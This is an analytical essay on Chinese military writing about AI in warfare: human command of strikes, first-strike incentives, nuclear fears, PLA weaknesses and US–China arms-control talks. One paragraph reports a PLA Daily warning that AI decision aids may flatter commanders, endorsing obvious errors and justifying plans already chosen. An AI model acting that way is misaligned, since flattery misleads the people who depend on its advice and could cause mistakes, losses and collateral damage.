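The majority's position is still the official one. Issue 17 of CNA's newsletter, from June 2022, covers a *PLA Daily* article by an officer of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The officer quotes Xi as saying that "on the issue of winning war, humans are the decisive factor", and that this will never change. The officer bases this claim on Marxism and concludes that the armed forces must keep working on morale, technical skill and political indoctrination.

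Xi's words support the majority, but they concern who wins wars, not who approves a strike. The same issue of the newsletter covers three other *PLA Daily* authors, who expect future weapons to analyse situations and make decisions for themselves, and unmanned systems to replace people in some dangerous or urgent missions. Both articles could be official policy without contradiction, and so could the formula "humans plan and AI executes", which the PLA preferred in January 2025, according to The Star. That formula sounds like a promise of human control, but it also fits the right-hand column of the table fairly well.

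Xi has kept to this pattern in 2026. In July he told the PLA to make more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, 2026). In November he and US President Donald Trump agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, so the agreement may not cover a drone's choice of target.

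A newer worry is that AI will tell officers what they want to hear. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports on a June article in the *PLA Daily* about models that cater to their users, even endorsing obvious errors. In a headquarters, such a model might justify a plan the commander had already chosen and leave out the alternatives. The article's author expects this to cause more tactical and strategic mistakes, losses and collateral damage.

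This supports the majority's view that AI should not replace commanders, but it also undermines the majority's remedy. If the software has shaped everything a commander knows, requiring the commander to sign the order is a weak safeguard, and it gets weaker as the commander becomes more confident.

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, challenges the official position most directly. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) used keywords to search more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number explicitly stating that a human commander makes the final decision, or is responsible for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of the increase reflects greater coverage of AI, as the number of articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles containing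 such assurances rose from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent.

Lim argues that Xi is undermining this promise by removing the commanders. After the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, the seven-member Central Military Commission was down to Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul had suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders might use AI decision aids to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in the *PLA Daily*. Similarly, none of the writers covered by the 2021 survey wanted AI to compensate for the "five incapables", the PLA's own list of what some officers cannot do, which includes judging a situation and making operational decisions.

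On the published record, Lim's evidence favours the majority view, while the argument about Xi points towards the future the minority expects, though brought about by political distrust instead of speed. The argument about Xi is much less certain. Empty posts do not show that software is filling them, and Lim gives no example of an AI system taking a decision away from an officer. The contrast between Xi and the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, is also weaker than it looks, because the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs and would presumably stop publishing promises of human command if he wanted it to.

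Lim is more convincing on why substitution would work badly. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration. *PLA Daily* authors discuss both bad data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to the quality of military AI. The problem is smaller for targeting and undersea tracking, which depend mainly on sensors. The purges would therefore do much more harm to the headquarters software that might replace a general than to the weapons that many PRC writers were already willing to let operate on their own.

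## What follows for the risk of war and for US policy

PRC writers want autonomous weapons largely for their speed, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan think could be dangerous. They warn of "actions that increase instability". Armies may gain more by striking first, cheap robots may make wars less costly to start, and weak states may grow bolder towards strong ones.

### Why AI might make war more likely

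The argument about first strikes is based on the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. Intelligentized forces depend on sensors, networks and computers, so whoever attacks these first slows the enemy's loop and can attack again before the enemy recovers. Chong Zhiqiang calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expects AI to strengthen it. Chong also imagines machines moving secretly through the deep sea or deep space to wait near important targets. Another writer suggests hiding weapons across a wide area in advance and using them together in a surprise attack.

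Some of the same technology should make first strikes less useful. A swarm is hard to destroy in one blow, so its owner is under less pressure to strike first than a force that relies on a few large data centres. The effect of AI on first strikes therefore depends on what each side builds, which the survey does not discuss.

Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang, and separately Chen Dongheng, expect governments to go to war more readily if they can send cheap robots instead of soldiers. This is plausible for a border clash or a raid, but less so for a war between China and the United States, which would put ships, cities and trade at risk even if robots flew the aircraft. Cheap robots could also help weaker countries "even the odds" against stronger ones, and help terrorists.

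A few PRC writers expect the opposite. They compare the destructive power of AI-enabled weapons to that of nuclear war, and argue that AI and networked devices will connect societies so closely that the damage would spread everywhere, which would give states good reason to restrain themselves. The nuclear comparison is weak, however. Leaders fear nuclear weapons because they know what one bomb does to a city, but nobody has seen an AI war on that scale, and such a war could begin with a few drones.

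Pollpeter and Kerrigan call these writers "dissenting voices" and cite two articles. One is by Zhao and Zhang, whom they also cite for the claims that AI helps first strikes, lowers the cost of war and emboldens the weak. Zhao and Zhang apparently listed reasons on both sides, so the dissent may consist of one article and part of another.

### Would the PLA strike first?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer what the PLA may do from what some PRC writers say about first strikes. In their executive summary, they write that the PLA may seek a first-mover advantage over the United States "during an armed conflict". In their concluding chapter, they write that the PLA "may seek to strike first using autonomous systems", without specifying that this would be during an armed conflict.

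Once a war has begun, any navy would like to hit the enemy's ships before they can fire. Starting the war is a political decision, and PRC writers mostly want humans to make it. The articles give some support to the claim about striking first during a war, but very little to the claim about starting one.

Even the first version has little support, since the passage on first strikes cites only four of the 52 articles. Zhao and Zhang's article reviews the ethics of intelligentized warfare, and their other points in the survey are mostly warnings, so they probably raised first strikes as a danger and not as advice. Li Minghai writes about flexibility, arguing that unmanned systems can switch between combat roles, which makes operations more "daring and risky". Only Chong and the writer on hidden weapons seem to treat striking first as an advantage to pursue.

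Pollpeter and Kerrigan have better evidence from outside the sample. They cite the Pentagon's 2020 report on the Chinese military for the view that the PLA's official strategy of "active defense" includes first strikes and possibly preemption, despite its name. If the Pentagon is right, the PLA already had reasons to strike early, and AI would make it easier to act on them. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the one in the concluding chapter.

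They also report finding no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war, which they say matches other work at CNA. Newspaper essays on how to win are unlikely to discuss this, so its absence may not show how officers think. If it did, it would be alarming, because an officer who considers only the benefits of striking first will underestimate the consequences. Bresnick's later search, which included terms such as "strategic stability", was better designed to find such a discussion.

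Chinese officials, at least, now talk about escalation. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could raise the risks of miscalculation and escalation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Neither a diplomat's speech nor an essay in the *PLA Daily* sets out China's actual plans for war.

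### The first strike that China fears

Chinese military researchers also worry that AI could help US forces detect, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in November 2026 and found that this concern was widespread. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises his findings. China's deterrent works only if enough missiles survive an American attack to hit back. China has about 620 warheads in total, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed, so China has less room for losses.

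Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut US nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Their estimate matters if Chinese planners believe it, even though it does not show that any American system works that fast. A quick decision would also be of little use unless the United States could find the missiles.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan asked what the PLA might be tempted to do because of AI, and their search terms were unlikely to turn up much about nuclear forces. Buckley's review covers the danger created by threats to those forces. Even if neither side wants a war, a government that expects to lose its missiles in the first minutes of one has a reason to fire them early, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to hurry too.

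China's visible responses have been less dangerous than that. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. More missiles in more places are harder to destroy, which should reduce the pressure to fire early. China is also testing AI to help its missiles get past defences.

Fear of American AI is probably not the main reason for China's nuclear build-up. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s China's leaders have based the size and shape of the force on who they judged their main adversary to be. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Zhang sees this growth as the same strategy applied to a new adversary, though many in Washington see it as a race for parity.

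Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, blames the state of nuclear relations between China and the United States more on widening gaps in perception than on deliberate design. Pollpeter's April 2023 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission shows the American side of such a gap. He said that a Chinese orbital bombardment system, which the PLA had tested in 2021, could give China "a potential global first-strike capability" and destabilise a crisis. He also called China's nuclear expansion "almost, to some extent, an existential problem" for the United States (*Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, 2023). Specialists in each country describe the other's weapons as tools for a first strike.

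### Could AI make up for the PLA's weaknesses?

Early in the 2021 report, Pollpeter and Kerrigan write that the PLA appears to see AI as a chance to offset American technological superiority. Their footnote cites only one newspaper article, by Chen Dongheng in *Study Times* in December 2017, which is weak evidence of what the PLA as a whole believes. Several other articles in the survey do say that AI could help the PLA catch up with or overtake the US military.

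Pollpeter and Kerrigan also infer that PRC writers who expect weak armies to beat strong ones may have the United States in mind as the strong one, which is probably right. But they note that weaker militaries could use the same logic to defend themselves against China. Taiwan is the obvious case. If cheap autonomous weapons favour the weaker side, they would help China against the US Navy but also help Taiwan against China, and an invasion of Taiwan would involve both contests at once.

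At the 2023 hearing, Gregory Allen, who had worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave a reason to take the offset idea seriously. He said Chinese strategic documents treat AI as a "leap frog technology" that lets a country skip a stage in which it is behind. He pointed to Ukraine, where soldiers adapt commercial drones to carry out crude long-range precision strikes for thousands of dollars, while a missile can cost more than $1 million. In his view, the US military is good at improving weapons that already work well but tends to ignore cheap, inferior ones until they threaten its advantage.

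Better technology would not fix every weakness. The "five incapables" of some PLA officers also include being unable to understand their superiors' intentions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. No article in the survey proposed decision software as a remedy, though it seems an obvious one for at least three of the five.

PRC writers may have left the idea out because they thought AI unsuited to the job, or because they were reluctant to tell readers of the army's newspaper that a machine should cover for its officers. The second explanation is plausible, since Maoist teaching makes people the decisive factor in war. In either case, the idea's absence from the press does not show that the PLA has rejected it.

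The officers still have these problems. In *Peace Disease*, a study of PLA readiness for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) concluded that the PLA could struggle in wartime with "dynamic targeting", or quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for. Their study drew partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have dealt with the PLA directly. Difficulty with dynamic targeting closely resembles the last of the five incapables, and PRC writers expect AI to do this kind of work well.

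*Peace Disease* describes other weaknesses that would be much harder for software to fix. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree during a battle. A faster computer would give them the same options sooner but wouldn't settle the disagreement. The purges have removed many experienced commanders, and the army, navy and air force still have trouble fighting together. Jones and colleagues also describe falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records, the kind of false reporting that Lim expects AI to repeat.

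They deliberately looked for weaknesses in the PLA because they think most studies dwell on its strengths. They also warn that every military, including their own, would face serious trouble in a war between major powers. Their findings are therefore a list of things that could go wrong, not a prediction that China would lose. They suggest that AI would help the PLA more with finding and hitting targets than with running a campaign.

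### Advice for the US military

Pollpeter and Kerrigan give the United States only a few sentences of advice. They want the US military to use more AI and autonomy and to work out how to defend these systems from attack. They add that talks with China about rules for military AI might improve US security.

They do not discuss how the first piece of advice fits with their warning about instability. If fast, automated forces tempt the PLA to strike first, American ones create a similar temptation, and the studies Buckley reviewed show that Chinese researchers are already worried. The risk depends largely on which systems the United States adopts, because AI that hunts for mobile nuclear launchers threatens a country's deterrent in a way that AI for scheduling repairs or helping a ship shoot down incoming missiles does not.

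Defending the systems is better advice, because an enemy gains less from striking first at networks that can survive an attack. But building such defences may slow adoption. Allen told the 2023 hearing that even if someone had arrived from the future with exactly the AI system the Pentagon wanted, cybersecurity and integration reviews would have kept it from troops for six months to a year. He meant this as a complaint, but a military also uses such reviews to find the flaws that PRC writers hope to exploit, so the Pentagon cannot just drop them.

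Jones and colleagues make a more aggressive recommendation, that in a war the United States and its partners use cyber, electronic, space and long-range weapons to attack the PLA's classified and unclassified networks, partly to set commanders and commissars against each other. This might work well against a conventional force, but if any of those networks also carried nuclear orders, leaders in Beijing could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

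### Talking to China about rules

Pollpeter and Kerrigan based their case for talks on PRC writers' ethical concerns, which they took as a sign that China was open to dialogue. Yuan Yi had proposed, without naming a country, that a major power be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. In December 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote an article with John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Fu called for official negotiations between China and the United States on AI weapons.

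China's official position, set out in a 2018 paper for a UN group on lethal autonomous weapons, was to support a ban only on "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those with no human control at all. China called arms control in this field "very complex" and opposed limits on developing the underlying technology because civilians use it too. Almost any weapon a military would want to buy has some human control, even if only a person who switches it on. Pollpeter and Kerrigan rightly concluded that the Chinese proposal would permit the vast majority of autonomous weapons.

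When asked about China's nuclear build-up at the April 2023 hearing, Pollpeter said Beijing had shown "time and time again" that it was not interested in any kind of arms control, including for AI. He thought Chinese leaders saw no benefit in talks and expected talks to favour the United States. The 2021 report had already noted how little China offered at the UN, but it drew a more hopeful conclusion.

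Pollpeter's pessimism was partly wrong. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called this an important point of agreement, but also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The principle was easy to accept, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision, and it does not cover the software used to warn them of an attack.

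More detailed proposals came in September 2026 from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which would address the main weakness of China's 2018 position by preventing the two governments from using the same words for very different weapons.

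Jiang's other idea was a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Officials could then use the hotline to explain that it was an accident. The existing crisis line gives little reason to expect this to work, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A hotline for events that unfold in minutes would therefore need Chinese officers who are allowed to answer before the leaders have agreed.

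When AsiaOne reported on the proposals, neither government had publicly endorsed them, although official talks on AI were planned. The agreement Bessent described in November, on human involvement in major military decisions, covers more than nuclear weapons but is just as vague about what involvement means. China is willing to agree to principles, which is more than Pollpeter expected in 2023, but it has not yet accepted a limit that would stop it from building something it wants.

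### Do technology controls work?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan did not discuss how to keep technology away from the PLA. Pollpeter did in 2023, but he said very little about AI then, apart from the remark on arms control. His earlier panel, at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Advanced Weapons* (2017), also included Todd Harrison and Elsa Kania, and the agenda does not show which of the three covered AI.

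Pollpeter told the commission that China's space and missile programmes showed "the limitations of 'decoupling'", the attempt to cut China off from American technology. In 1999 Congress banned Chinese rockets from launching satellites with American parts, and in 2011 it restricted contact between NASA and China. Pollpeter thought these controls had probably slowed China down, but it still became a leading space power. He credited long-term planning, generous funding, better management and a younger, better-educated workforce, along with help from Russia and Ukraine, theft, and the copying of ideas such as reusable rockets.

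Pollpeter did not apply this to the advanced chips that train AI, which the United States has restricted since October 2022, and he warned that each industry has its own characteristics. He attributed the failure in space partly to other countries' willingness to sell. For chips, the Netherlands and Japan had announced their own export controls by the time of the hearing, and Allen said that American companies designed more than 95 percent of the chips China used to train large AI models in data centres.

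Other evidence from the hearing also suggests that controls can work for some products. Chad Ohlandt of RAND said that China had long struggled to build high-performance jet engines because Western manufacturers kept their methods secret, often without patenting them. Pollpeter found that cases of illegal export to China often involved radiation-resistant chips, and he thought that a lack of better ones might help explain why Chinese spacecraft wore out sooner. Chips may therefore be harder for China to develop than rockets were. According to Stanciuc, a US commission reported in November 2026 that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, which suggests that Chinese substitutes are not yet good enough.

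The better US chip export controls work, the more reason Chinese planners have to fear an American first strike. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Beijing's worry about its nuclear missiles.
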